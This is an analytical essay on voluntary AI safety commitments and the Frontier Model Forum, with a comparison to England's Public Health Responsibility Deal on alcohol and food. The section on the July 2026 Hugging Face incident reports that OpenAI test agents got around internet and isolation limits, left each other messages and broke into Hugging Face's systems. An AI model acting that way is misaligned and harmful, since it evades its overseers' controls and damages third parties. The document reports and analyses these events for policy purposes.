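Two of the signatories, Mistral and Cohere, had a poor record on earlier promises. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a framework in December 2025, and Cohere's framework was the weakest of the 12. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

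### Specific, checkable and costly to break

A voluntary commitment is more likely to change a company's behavior if it states exactly what the company must do, if outsiders can check compliance, and if breaking it has consequences for the company. None of the four sets of commitments meets all three conditions.

| Commitments | Is it specific? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does a breach cost anything? |
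|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Mostly no. Companies promised to "protect children" without saying how. | Mostly no. Only the promise of public reporting requires companies to publish anything. | No penalty. |
| Seoul, 2024 | Partly. Companies owed a document by a set date, but chose their own thresholds. | Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but not whether the company follows it. | No penalty in the text. California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. |
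| White House accord, 2026 | Partly. It has dates, but no minimum content for audits or standards. | Only if companies publish details. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. | No penalty, though failure might encourage Congress to legislate. |
| Paris call, 2026 | Mostly no. It has no timetable. | Potentially yes, if the public collection of test results appears. | No penalty. |

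The Seoul deadline suggests that companies are more likely to keep specific commitments. Each company owed one recognisable document by a known date, so anyone could see who had missed it. Of the 20 companies, 12 eventually produced one. Companies did worse on the vaguer parts of the same commitments, such as saying what level of risk would be intolerable. But writing a document is also easier than giving up a model, and companies may have kept this promise for that reason rather than because it was specific.

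Verification is weakest for the security of model weights, where failure would do the most harm. Anyone can read a company's report on what its model can do, but only people inside the company can see how well it guards the weights. The accord's auditors could fill this gap because they will work inside the companies, but the accord requires them to report to the board and does not require anyone to publish their findings. A board might act on a damning report without customers or journalists knowing that the report existed.

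Companies that broke their voluntary commitments have usually faced little beyond criticism, but this has begun to change. Companies once wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. According to Stelling and colleagues, the California law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, and it is not yet clear what counts as a violation.

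Penalties of this kind are hard to apply to vague promises. A prosecutor can show that a company failed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to show that it had failed to act "as appropriate". The California law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can reduce its risk of being fined for breaking its own framework by promising less in it. There is no evidence that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for this reason, but any company's lawyers could make the same calculation. SB-53 requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets developers set those thresholds. A law that set a minimum level of safety would be harder to avoid through careful drafting.

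The accord's signatories could make their commitments easier to check without waiting for a law. Each could name its auditor, say what the auditor can inspect and publish a summary of the findings. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its earlier voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

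## What joint problem-solving has produced

Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about attacks and dangerous capabilities, jointly write guidance on testing and security, and have helped pay for a $12 million research fund. The fund has paid for at least one test that a developer has used, but it is much less clear whether any of this work has made a model safer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no public sign that the Forum helped to warn anyone.

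### How the information-sharing agreement works

All the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a jailbreak that might also work on other companies' models. Anthropic first has to decide whether the agreement covers it. The agreement covers three categories of information:

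- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and "data poisoning", which means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe who the attackers are, how they work or what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

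A jailbreak is a vulnerability, so Anthropic may share it under the agreement, which is voluntary. Only the six member firms can send or receive information. The Forum provides the legal and technical system for the exchange and says this system keeps the information confidential.

If Microsoft receives the warning, it may use the information only for the nine safety or security purposes that the Frontier Model Forum lists. For example, it could test its own models against the jailbreak or improve the systems that monitor for misuse.

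The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement include no deadline for sending a warning and no penalty for failing to send one. A member could receive warnings for years without sending any, and outsiders would not know because the exchange is confidential.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum had tried a simpler kind of sharing before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. These are the only specific examples it has given. The companies published this material themselves, so the Forum's contribution was to get it to the right people, perhaps sooner than they would otherwise have seen it.

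The main account of what followed is the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. According to the update, members had shared information in the categories the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a good or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus spreads, for example, could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The Forum also built datasets for testing how models respond to these prompts.

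In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe the improvements or say how many there were.

Outside reporting has confirmed one subject of the exchanges. In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation is training a new model on an existing model's answers, and it is adversarial when the existing model's owner has forbidden it. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

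AI companies have a safety reason to prevent this copying, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but they also have a strong commercial reason. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. The companies would therefore want to cooperate even if they did not care about safety. The example shows that rivals can use the Forum to exchange sensitive information, but it is weak evidence that they share information that would embarrass them or cost them money.

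The public cannot check how many warnings members have sent, which members sent them, how quickly, or what the recipients changed. The Forum could publish much of this without helping attackers. To use invented figures, it might report that members sent 60 warnings in a year, that 25 of them described attacks that also worked on another member's model, and that the companies blocked 20 of those attacks within a month. It could also say how many of the six members had sent at least one warning, which would reveal free-riding without naming anyone.

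Even those figures would not show how much the agreement had helped, since companies might have found some of the attacks themselves. It would be better to compare how long members took to block an attack with how long similar developers took without a warning.

The sharing has also stayed narrower than the Forum's founders intended. They gave it a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information on AI risks. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with outside developers. In May it was still working to include them and was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

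### Reports and issue briefs

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Most of them concern safety frameworks or tests for biological and cyber risks. A March 2025 brief divides the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should share only with trusted experts and those it should keep private. Experts from outside the member firms took part in the meetings that informed this brief and two others on biology.

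The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) claims "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks, but it names no company that changed its practices to follow one of the Forum's documents, and no standard or law that incorporated one. The Forum depends on its members' fees, so it would have good reason to mention such a success.

Similarities between the Forum's guidance and its members' policies would not prove that the guidance had influenced the policies. The Forum wrote its July 2024 brief on security to explain how companies already approached the subject. Its May 2025 brief on biological risk describes an "emerging industry consensus" about when a model needs more assessment or stronger safeguards. If Google's framework uses the same threshold as that brief, Google may have followed the Forum, or the Forum may have recorded what Google and other members already thought.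 Such a brief can still help a newcomer without its own policy.

The Forum published its brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, three months before the Seoul signatories' deadline for publishing their frameworks, so companies could have used it while writing them. The Forum's first four technical reports, which explain how to put a framework into practice, came out between April and August 2025, after the deadline. They cannot have shaped the frameworks that companies published on time, though they may have improved later versions.

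If the technical reports improved members' frameworks, the improvement was not enough to earn high marks. Stelling and colleagues' 2025 scores covered all six Forum members, and even the best framework earned only about a third of the marks. Some companies may not have had time to revise their frameworks by then. A fairer test would compare members' and non-members' frameworks before and after the reports came out. If only members had added the recommended practices, that would be good evidence that the reports had an effect.

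The Frontier Model Forum has also tried to influence US officials. It has submitted five written comments to the government, on subjects such as the misuse of models and the security of AI agents. On 14 May 2026 it presented its ideas on information sharing and incident reporting at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three weeks later it testified before a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity. To find out whether officials used its ideas, one could compare NIST's drafts from before and after the Forum commented on them, and check whether other organisations had asked for the same changes.

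### The AI Safety Fund and its virology test

The AI Safety Fund pays researchers outside the member companies. The Forum's four founding firms set it up in late 2023 with the philanthropic donors Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totalled $12 million, four times the Forum's revenue for the 2025 financial year.

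| Round | Recipients | Total | Average grant | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (from April 2024) | 12 | $4 million | About $333,000 | Biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI |
| Second (November 2025) | 11 | More than $5.2 million | At least $473,000 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

The two rounds total just over $9.2 million. Elsewhere in the same annual report, the Frontier Model Forum puts the total at more than $10 million and does not explain the difference.

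The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Researchers who want to test the members' models now apply to an organisation that those members run. Four of the six company directors on the Forum's board in 2025 worked in policy or public affairs. A researcher hoping for a second grant might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a member company. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an independent manager would reduce the risk.

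The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark built by the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, test whether an AI model can give practical help when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong. A model that does this well might help legitimate scientists, but it might also help someone without laboratory experience make a biological weapon.

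Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test. At least one developer, Anthropic, has used it and reported the results in the May 2025 system card (a public safety report) for its Claude Opus 4 model. AI companies and philanthropists both paid for the test, but an organisation that does not sell AI models wrote the questions. That makes it harder for a developer to choose questions on which its own model will look safe.

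The test's effect on safety depends on whether the results change what developers do, for example whether a high score leads one to strengthen a model's safeguards before release. SecureBio might also have found the money elsewhere, so the fund deserves full credit only if its grant made the work possible or much faster.

The annual report describes results from one other grantee, Nemesys Insights, which wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025 it had not released them, because they still had to be reviewed to determine whether the prompts themselves would reveal dangerous information. This is a sensible reason for delay, but outsiders could not yet judge the work.

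### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of sharing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages on a shared system and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. The Forum's sharing agreement covers this kind of failure, since it includes both offensive cyber capabilities and models that act on their own.

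The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
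| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

#### When governments and other developers found out

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had already told the FBI about it by the time OpenAI got in touch about it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relied on reporting by Reuters. Neither company then knew, or at least neither had told the other, that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July mentioned a report to law enforcement.

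It is unclear when OpenAI itself first told the US government. On 23 July the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the incident, and the White House's cyber office had not answered the same question. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites only OpenAI's public statement and press reports. The Forum had testified at the subcommittee's hearing on AI security eight weeks earlier.

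OpenAI's role was public by 21 July, and there is no public record of whether other developers knew earlier. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that AI company leaders were publicly pressing OpenAI for more information. This suggests that they had not learned enough through private channels, though OpenAI may have briefed some rivals and not others.

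In its first announcement and the updates to it, OpenAI (2026) names several organisations that it told or worked with: Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software, the owners of other services its agents had used, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Neither the announcement nor the August summary mentions the Forum. The Forum's list of publications had nothing on the incident either, and its next brief, on 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools.

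There is no public evidence that the Forum or any other standing group played a part, though the Forum may have helped in private, since its members share information in confidence. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood does not resolve this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the first signs in May and the days when OpenAI was deciding whom to tell.

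#### Whether sharing could have helped

The signs in late May were the sort of near miss that the Forum wants its members to share. It had published its brief on the subject on 12 May, the same day an OpenAI agent left its first message for the other agents. A warning at the end of May would have given the other members about six weeks to check their own systems before the attack on Hugging Face. They had reason to check, because by September three of them, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had also confirmed failures to contain their models.

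However, OpenAI was poorly placed to send a warning, because the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. A warning also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents unless another member had replied that it had seen the same behaviour and knew how to prevent it. OpenAI's internal reporting was therefore a bigger problem than any weakness in the Forum's agreement, and OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate concerns.

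Sharing could have helped more after the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected that the agent came from a frontier developer because it was so sophisticated. His company was not a member of the Forum, so it could not use the Forum's agreement to ask all the leading developers to search their logs. If it could have asked them on 14 July, OpenAI might have found the cause several days earlier. The delay mattered because the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own networks until 19 July, when they gained full control of a group of research computers.

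Two people told Reuters that Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July led OpenAI to realise that its agent was responsible. OpenAI dates the discovery to 20 July and said Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies, without specifying them. If Reuters' sources are right, a private warning system could have alerted OpenAI sooner than the blog post did.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, proposes an exchange of this kind, in which the main AI developers and cloud computing companies would work together to detect and stop attacks by AI agents. It also proposes a standard format for alerts, so that a victim could send every company the same usable information. Cloud companies would be valuable members because an attack may pass through their systems even when neither the attacker nor the victim knows where it began.

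The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Covino and colleagues think it fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law. European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that caused most of the damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Voluntary sharing is most needed in cases like this, where no official can demand an answer by a fixed date.

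More evidence may come from a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, against OpenAI over the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. If both are right, the Forum's members have had a lot of information to share with one another. Documents from the case could show how much of it OpenAI shared, and when.

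## What partnerships with food and alcohol companies achieved

AI companies publish too little about their working groups for outsiders to measure their effects. The English Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, is much better documented. Hundreds of food and drinks companies and other organisations promised to improve public health, and most had to publish plans for doing so. The government also paid university researchers to judge how much of this would have happened anyway. They concluded that the Deal had probably brought about 11 per cent of the actions companies listed on alcohol and 26 per cent of those on food.

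### Pledges, plans and reports

Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, launched the Deal in March 2011. He said that companies, charities and public health bodies could together achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". In 2008, when his party was in opposition, he had already set up a commission of food, alcohol, retail and fitness companies to advise on public health. A Unilever executive chaired it, and Unilever supplied its premises and secretariat, according to Hawkins and McCambridge.

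A plenary group of senior people from business, charities and public health oversaw the Deal. Four networks under it covered food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and a fifth, on behaviour change, lasted until 2013. The networks wrote about 40 collective pledges, and an organisation became a partner by signing at least one. It then normally had to write a delivery plan for keeping the pledge and report on its progress every spring. The Department of Health published the plans and reports on a website. By 2016 the Deal had 776 partners.

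Some pledges were specific. Alcohol companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80 per cent of products on shop shelves would carry the number of units of alcohol, the official drinking guidelines and a warning about drinking in pregnancy. They also promised to remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the market by December 2015. Other pledges were much vaguer, such as one to give pub customers "simple and consistent information" about units.

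The Deal's partners had to publish more than the signatories of the 2026 White House accord, who do not have to publish a plan or a yearly report. But a company that broke a pledge or failed to report faced no penalty, and the reporting soon got worse. In April 2012 the Department's form for the labelling pledge had eight numerical questions about progress. A year later, the Department only asked companies to describe their progress in words.

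In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a 2015 study of the alcohol pledges, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues followed up 93 delivery plans that seemed to contain something new. Companies reported on 92 per cent of these plans in 2013 but only 75 per cent in 2014, and about one in seven of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text word for word. When companies submitted new reports on the food pledges, the Department's website overwrote the 2013 ones, so researchers could not easily compare the two years.

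### The industry majority and the health groups that left

The plenary group had 21 members: 16 from major industries, two from non-governmental organisations, two from government and one academic. Industry also held 11 of the 15 seats in the alcohol network, including the chair, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), which brought together the results of the whole evaluation. In both groups, companies and their trade associations had enough seats to win a two-thirds vote on their own.

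Six health organisations had taken part in early discussions about the alcohol network but withdrew before the launch: the Royal College of Physicians, the British Medical Association, the British Liver Trust, the British Association for the Study of the Liver, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and Alcohol Concern. They objected to the alcohol industry's conflict of interest and to the weak measures under discussion, and said it was unclear what would happen if companies broke their promises.

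Their departure probably increased industry's majority. If each of the six had taken one seat and the other 15 members had stayed, industry would have held 11 of 21 seats, or 52 per cent instead of 73 per cent. It would still have had a simple majority but would have been three votes short of two-thirds. Health groups that refuse to join an industry-led body can avoid adding to its credibility, but they also leave it with fewer critics.

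Others tried to change the network from inside. A public health academic co-chaired it with the head of a drinks trade association, and Cancer Research UK and the Faculty of Public Health were among the members. In summer 2013 the government dropped its plan for a minimum price per unit of alcohol in England, a measure that health groups supported and the industry opposed. Nearly all the remaining health organisations then resigned. According to Hawkins and McCambridge, the two that stayed had financial ties to the alcohol industry. The network kept meeting in 2014 in the hope that the others would return, and the government closed it in 2015.

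### Judging additionality without a control group

The evaluators read each delivery plan and judged whether the company would have acted without the Deal. They relied on this judgment because they had no identical country that had no Deal to compare with England, nobody had systematically recorded what the companies were doing before it began, and changes in the nation's health would have taken years to appear.

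They sorted the plans into three main groups by how likely they judged it that the Deal had made a difference, and illustrated each with an invented example. If a company promised to remove 30 million units of alcohol by developing new low-alcohol drinks, the Deal had probably brought this about. If a company had already labelled 70 per cent of its beers and planned to label the rest, the Deal had possibly contributed. If a company wrote that its labels had met the standard since 2007, the Deal had added nothing.

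Four researchers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine coded the plans for the alcohol and food studies. Two of them rated each plan separately and compared their answers, and a third helped if they could not agree. The Department of Health, which ran the Deal, funded their work but had no role in its design or interpretation.

For alcohol, the evaluators examined four of the eight pledges and counted 432 actions in the companies' plans. The Deal probably brought about 49 of them (11 per cent) and possibly 104 more (24 per cent). The other 279 (65 per cent) had already happened or were under way when the Deal began.

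The food results were better. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, counted 312 actions under six pledges. The Deal had probably brought about 82 of them (26 per cent) and possibly another 116 (37 per cent), while 114 (37 per cent) were already under way. The 2018 synthesis gives 15 per cent for physical activity and 7 per cent for health at work, the other two networks.

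The Deal was responsible for about a quarter of the food actions if it caused none of the "possible" ones, and for 63 per cent if it caused all of them. For alcohol, the figure is only 35 per cent even if the Deal caused every "possible" action.

#### How far to trust the percentages

Companies wrote their own plans, and a company that wants credit for an action has a reason to present it as new. The evaluators accepted what the plans said, so they probably credited the Deal with too much. They thought it unlikely that many companies had understated their efforts, though some had received little guidance on what to write.

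The method could also give the Deal too little credit. A company that expected the Deal might have started work before the launch, and the evaluators would have counted that work as already under way. Some older actions also resulted from an earlier agreement with government. Alcohol companies had agreed in 2007 to put unit content, drinking guidelines and pregnancy warnings on their labels, and had largely done so by 2011. The Deal's labelling pledge therefore added little, though the 2007 agreement may have had a large effect.

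Every action also has equal weight in the percentages. One company reported removing 1.6 million units of alcohol from its products and another reported removing 111 million, but each counts as one action, as does a promise to print a website address on a label. If the new actions were unusually large, the Deal achieved more than the 11 per cent figure implies.

The evaluators tested their coding by comparing the companies' 2013 progress reports with 27 of the 137 alcohol plans that they thought contained nothing new. In 26 cases the report was consistent with the plan. This shows that the companies gave the same account in both documents and that the evaluators had read it correctly, but it is weaker evidence of what the companies would have done without the Deal.

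However, interviews support the main finding. For *An evaluation of the Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Durand, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) interviewed 50 people, most from partner organisations. Many said they had chosen pledges that matched what they were already doing or planning. One business partner said of the pledges on calorie labels and trans fats, "we were already doing it, so why not sign to it?" Companies had little reason to admit this if it was false. I therefore trust the finding that most of the alcohol actions were not new, and treat 11 per cent as a rough estimate.

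### What happens to 100 alcohol actions

In the study, 65% of the actions that drinks companies and retailers listed in their delivery plans were already under way. The Deal probably or possibly brought about the other 35%, but those actions could improve health only if they worked.

Of the 93 plans that seemed to contain something new, 37 were about labelling, 22 about reducing the alcohol in drinks, 18 about advertising and 16 about under-age sales. If those 35 actions divide in the same way, about 14 are about labelling, 8 about alcohol content, 7 about advertising and 6 about under-age sales.

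*Are the Public Health Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges likely to improve public health?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) drew on 14 research reviews for evidence on whether such measures reduce drinking.

| Type of action | New actions out of 100 | Does it reduce drinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 14 | Probably not. Labels can inform drinkers, but they rarely change how much people drink. |
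| Under-age sales | 6 | Yes, where the authorities enforce the law. No review had tested the particular age-check schemes in the pledge. |
| Advertising | 7 | Perhaps, for keeping posters away from schools. Industry-funded "responsible drinking" messages do not appear to work. |
| Alcohol content | 8 | Unclear. It depends on whether weaker drinks replace stronger ones. |

The six actions on under-age sales are the best candidates for measures known to work. About a third of the choices companies made under the advertising pledge concerned posters near schools, which would add two or three more actions. On this generous count, 8 or 9 of the original 100 actions were new and of a kind likely to reduce drinking. The number falls to about three if we count only actions that the Deal *probably* brought about and assume they were spread evenly across the four types.

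Even these few actions may have done less than the research suggests. The clearest successes against under-age drinking came from programmes that combined community campaigns with stricter enforcement of licensing laws, whereas the pledge relied on shops and pubs asking young-looking customers for proof of age. A pilot project in Shropshire checked one of these schemes and found that a third of the licensed premises failed to follow it. The advertising pledge covered posters within 100 metres of a school, but the study behind the idea had found effects from advertisements up to 453 metres away.

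The pledge on alcohol content had the most new activity. The evaluators judged that the Deal had probably prompted 36 per cent of the action under this pledge, and possibly another 43 per cent. The companies involved had a large share of the market, so even a small change to a popular beer could have affected many people. But of the 18 companies that reported in 2014, 12 were promoting low-alcohol drinks and 10 were launching new ones, while only 5 were taking alcohol out of existing products. A new low-alcohol beer reduces drinking if people buy it instead of a stronger one, but may increase drinking if they buy both. The research reviews suggest that people are more likely to switch if the weaker drink is cheaper, but the pledge did not cover price.

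The measures with the best evidence, such as higher prices, shorter opening hours and legal limits on advertising, would all reduce sales. None of the pledges raised the price of alcohol. *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response to alcohol* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2015) reports that 75 per cent of the measures in the alcohol pledges aimed to give consumers information or more choice. The food pledges also left out restrictions on marketing and had no specific target for sugar.

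### Why companies joined, and what they wanted changed

Most businesses told Durand and colleagues that they had joined largely for their reputation. They wanted to be seen supporting the government, or worried about how it would look if they stayed out. Fewer said they hoped to avoid regulation. Several valued the access to officials, and one used its membership to show potential customers that it was socially responsible.

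A company could get these benefits by signing a pledge it had already kept. It would still appear on the government's website and could go to the meetings. A harder pledge brought the same recognition but also the risk of failing in public, so many partners chose pledges they were sure they could keep.

Membership changed some companies' behaviour. Some partners said that they had started work in an area they might not otherwise have considered, or had brought forward something they would have done eventually. One said it now included staff absence in its annual report as a direct result of the Deal. Others began to monitor their work more closely. These effects were modest for a policy that its founder had presented as a faster alternative to legislation.

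Several businesses worried about free-riding. A company that cut the salt in its food might lose customers to a rival on the same street that did not. Some partners wanted the Deal to have "more teeth", and people in every group of interviewees thought the Department should hold partners to account if they failed to deliver. Yet many businesses rejected formal sanctions because the Deal was voluntary. They seem to have wanted pressure on their competitors without much risk to themselves, and the Deal had no way to apply it.

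### Trans fats: 90 companies sign the easy pledge, 11 the hard one

Artificial trans fats are cheap fats that lengthen the shelf life of food and increase the risk of heart disease. The Deal had two pledges on them. A company could declare that it did not use them or promise to remove them from its products within 12 months.

Ninety organisations signed the first pledge. *An evaluation of a public–private partnership to reduce artificial trans fatty acids* (Knai, James and colleagues, 2017) found that 82 of them had already removed trans fats or begun to do so before the Deal. This is unsurprising, because only a company that had stopped using trans fats could truthfully sign. The Department still asked these companies for a "delivery plan", in which they had to say when they had met the pledge.

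Only 11 organisations signed the second pledge, including five caterers and two universities but no large food manufacturers or fast-food producers. The evaluators judged that the Deal had probably encouraged three of the 11 to make changes and possibly encouraged another five. The harder pledge thus had a much higher success rate among its signatories than the first pledge, which changed almost nothing but would have looked more successful if judged by the number of signatures.

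So little was left to do partly because an earlier voluntary effort had succeeded. The Food Standards Agency, a government body, had helped food companies to change their recipes in the years before the Deal. Trans fats fell to less than 1 per cent of the vegetable oils used in British food production, and by 2007 average consumption was below the recommended limit. This is good evidence that companies will sometimes remove a harmful ingredient without a law requiring it. Food scientists could replace trans fats with other oils, and customers did not have to buy fewer biscuits.

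Trans fats remained in food that the voluntary approach had not reached. Some kebab meals contained more than 5 grams of them, and someone who ate a lot of takeaway food could still consume far more than the recommended limit. Small takeaway shops had little public reputation to protect and no reason to join the Deal. A legal limit would have covered them, as Denmark's did from 2003. Knai and colleagues reviewed the international research and found that national and local bans were the most effective way to remove trans fats from food, while voluntary limits had mixed results.

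Some large companies came to prefer a law. In October 2015 Kellogg, Mars, Mondelēz and Nestlé joined health and consumer groups in asking the European Commission to consider a legal limit of 2 grams of trans fat per 100 grams of fat. Such a law costs little for companies that have already paid to change their recipes, and it stops competitors from using the cheaper ingredient.

### Salt before and after 2011

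Britain's salt programme is the best evidence for voluntary agreements with the food industry. It began in the early 2000s under the Food Standards Agency, which set salt targets for different types of food, asked companies to meet them and ran campaigns to warn the public about salt. Average salt intake fell by 16 per cent, according to research cited in Knai and colleagues' study of the food pledges. Manufacturers could lower the salt in bread or soup gradually, so customers hardly noticed, and shared targets reduced the risk that one company's soup would taste bland beside its rivals'.

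Like the Deal, the salt programme was voluntary, but a government agency chose its targets. The agency could also check the overall result without relying on companies' progress reports, because surveys measured the salt in people's urine over 24 hours.

Salt reduction became one of the Deal's food pledges in 2011. Nearly half of the companies that signed the pledge planned to change their recipes, but the evaluators credited none of this work to the Deal. Some of the people Durand and colleagues interviewed regarded salt reduction as a success but credited it to the Food Standards Agency.

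Laverty and colleagues (2019) later used the urine surveys to test whether progress changed in 2011. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a policy with the trend after it. Between 2003 and 2010, average daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women. After 2011, the decline slowed to 0.11 grams a year for men and 0.07 grams for women. After four years at the slower rate, men were eating about 0.36 grams more salt a day than if the earlier trend had continued, compared with an official recommended maximum of 6 grams a day.

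Using a computer model, Laverty and colleagues estimated that the slowdown had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018.

These estimates depend on the assumption that salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate. The decline might have slowed anyway, because companies had probably made the easiest cuts first. Other changes around 2011 could also have affected the trend, and there was no similar country without the Deal for comparison. The study is therefore better evidence that progress slowed than that the Deal was the sole cause. But it does make it hard to argue that giving companies more control over the programme sped up progress, as Lansley had hoped.

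### Sugar: a voluntary target and a tax

The Deal had no pledge specifically on sugar. Food companies said they had cut a lot of sugar under the pledge to reduce calories, but Knai and colleagues found that the companies' progress reports did not support this claim. Between 2006 and 2014, the amount of sugar in the food and drink British households bought to consume at home rose by 11 per cent.

The government then tried two approaches to sugar at almost the same time. In 2016 it asked companies to cut the sugar in foods such as biscuits, cakes, yoghurts and breakfast cereals by 20 per cent by 2020. The cuts were voluntary, but officials set the target and published the results. The government also announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, which began in April 2018. Companies paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with 8 grams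 or more.

Official figures show that between 2015 and 2020 the average sugar content of foods sold by retailers and manufacturers in the voluntary programme fell by 3.5 per cent, while that of soft drinks covered by the levy fell by 46 per cent.

The levy does not account for all of that difference. Drinks companies can replace sugar with artificial sweeteners, but cakes also need sugar for bulk and texture. Some drinks companies were already selling more low-sugar products before the government announced the levy. But the levy gave them a strong reason to go further, because a company that cut its drink from 9 grams of sugar to just under 5 paid nothing. It also applied to competitors that would never have signed a pledge. The prospect of the levy led many companies to change their recipes during the two years between its announcement and its start.

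The salt programme did much better than the sugar programme, although both had government targets and independent figures on the results. The cost and difficulty of the change probably explain much of the difference. A company can take a little salt out of soup cheaply, but a biscuit with a fifth less sugar may need a new recipe and lose customers. This fits the earlier example of two AI firms, in which a cheap safeguard needed no penalty but an expensive one did.

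### The EU Alcohol and Health Forum

The European Commission set up the EU Alcohol and Health Forum in 2007 as part of its strategy to reduce harm from alcohol. Its members included drinks companies, advertisers and health groups, and each had to make its own commitments and report on them. Because members did not choose from a shared list of pledges, as the Deal's partners did, their efforts were harder to compare.

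The Commission's alcohol strategy expired in 2012. Health groups pressed for a new one, but in 2015 the Commission made clear that it did not plan to write one. That June, about 20 health organisations resigned together from the Forum. The Forum was a voluntary body meant to support a wider public policy, and that policy no longer existed. The organisations also doubted that the commitments made by the Forum's members were reducing the harm from alcohol.

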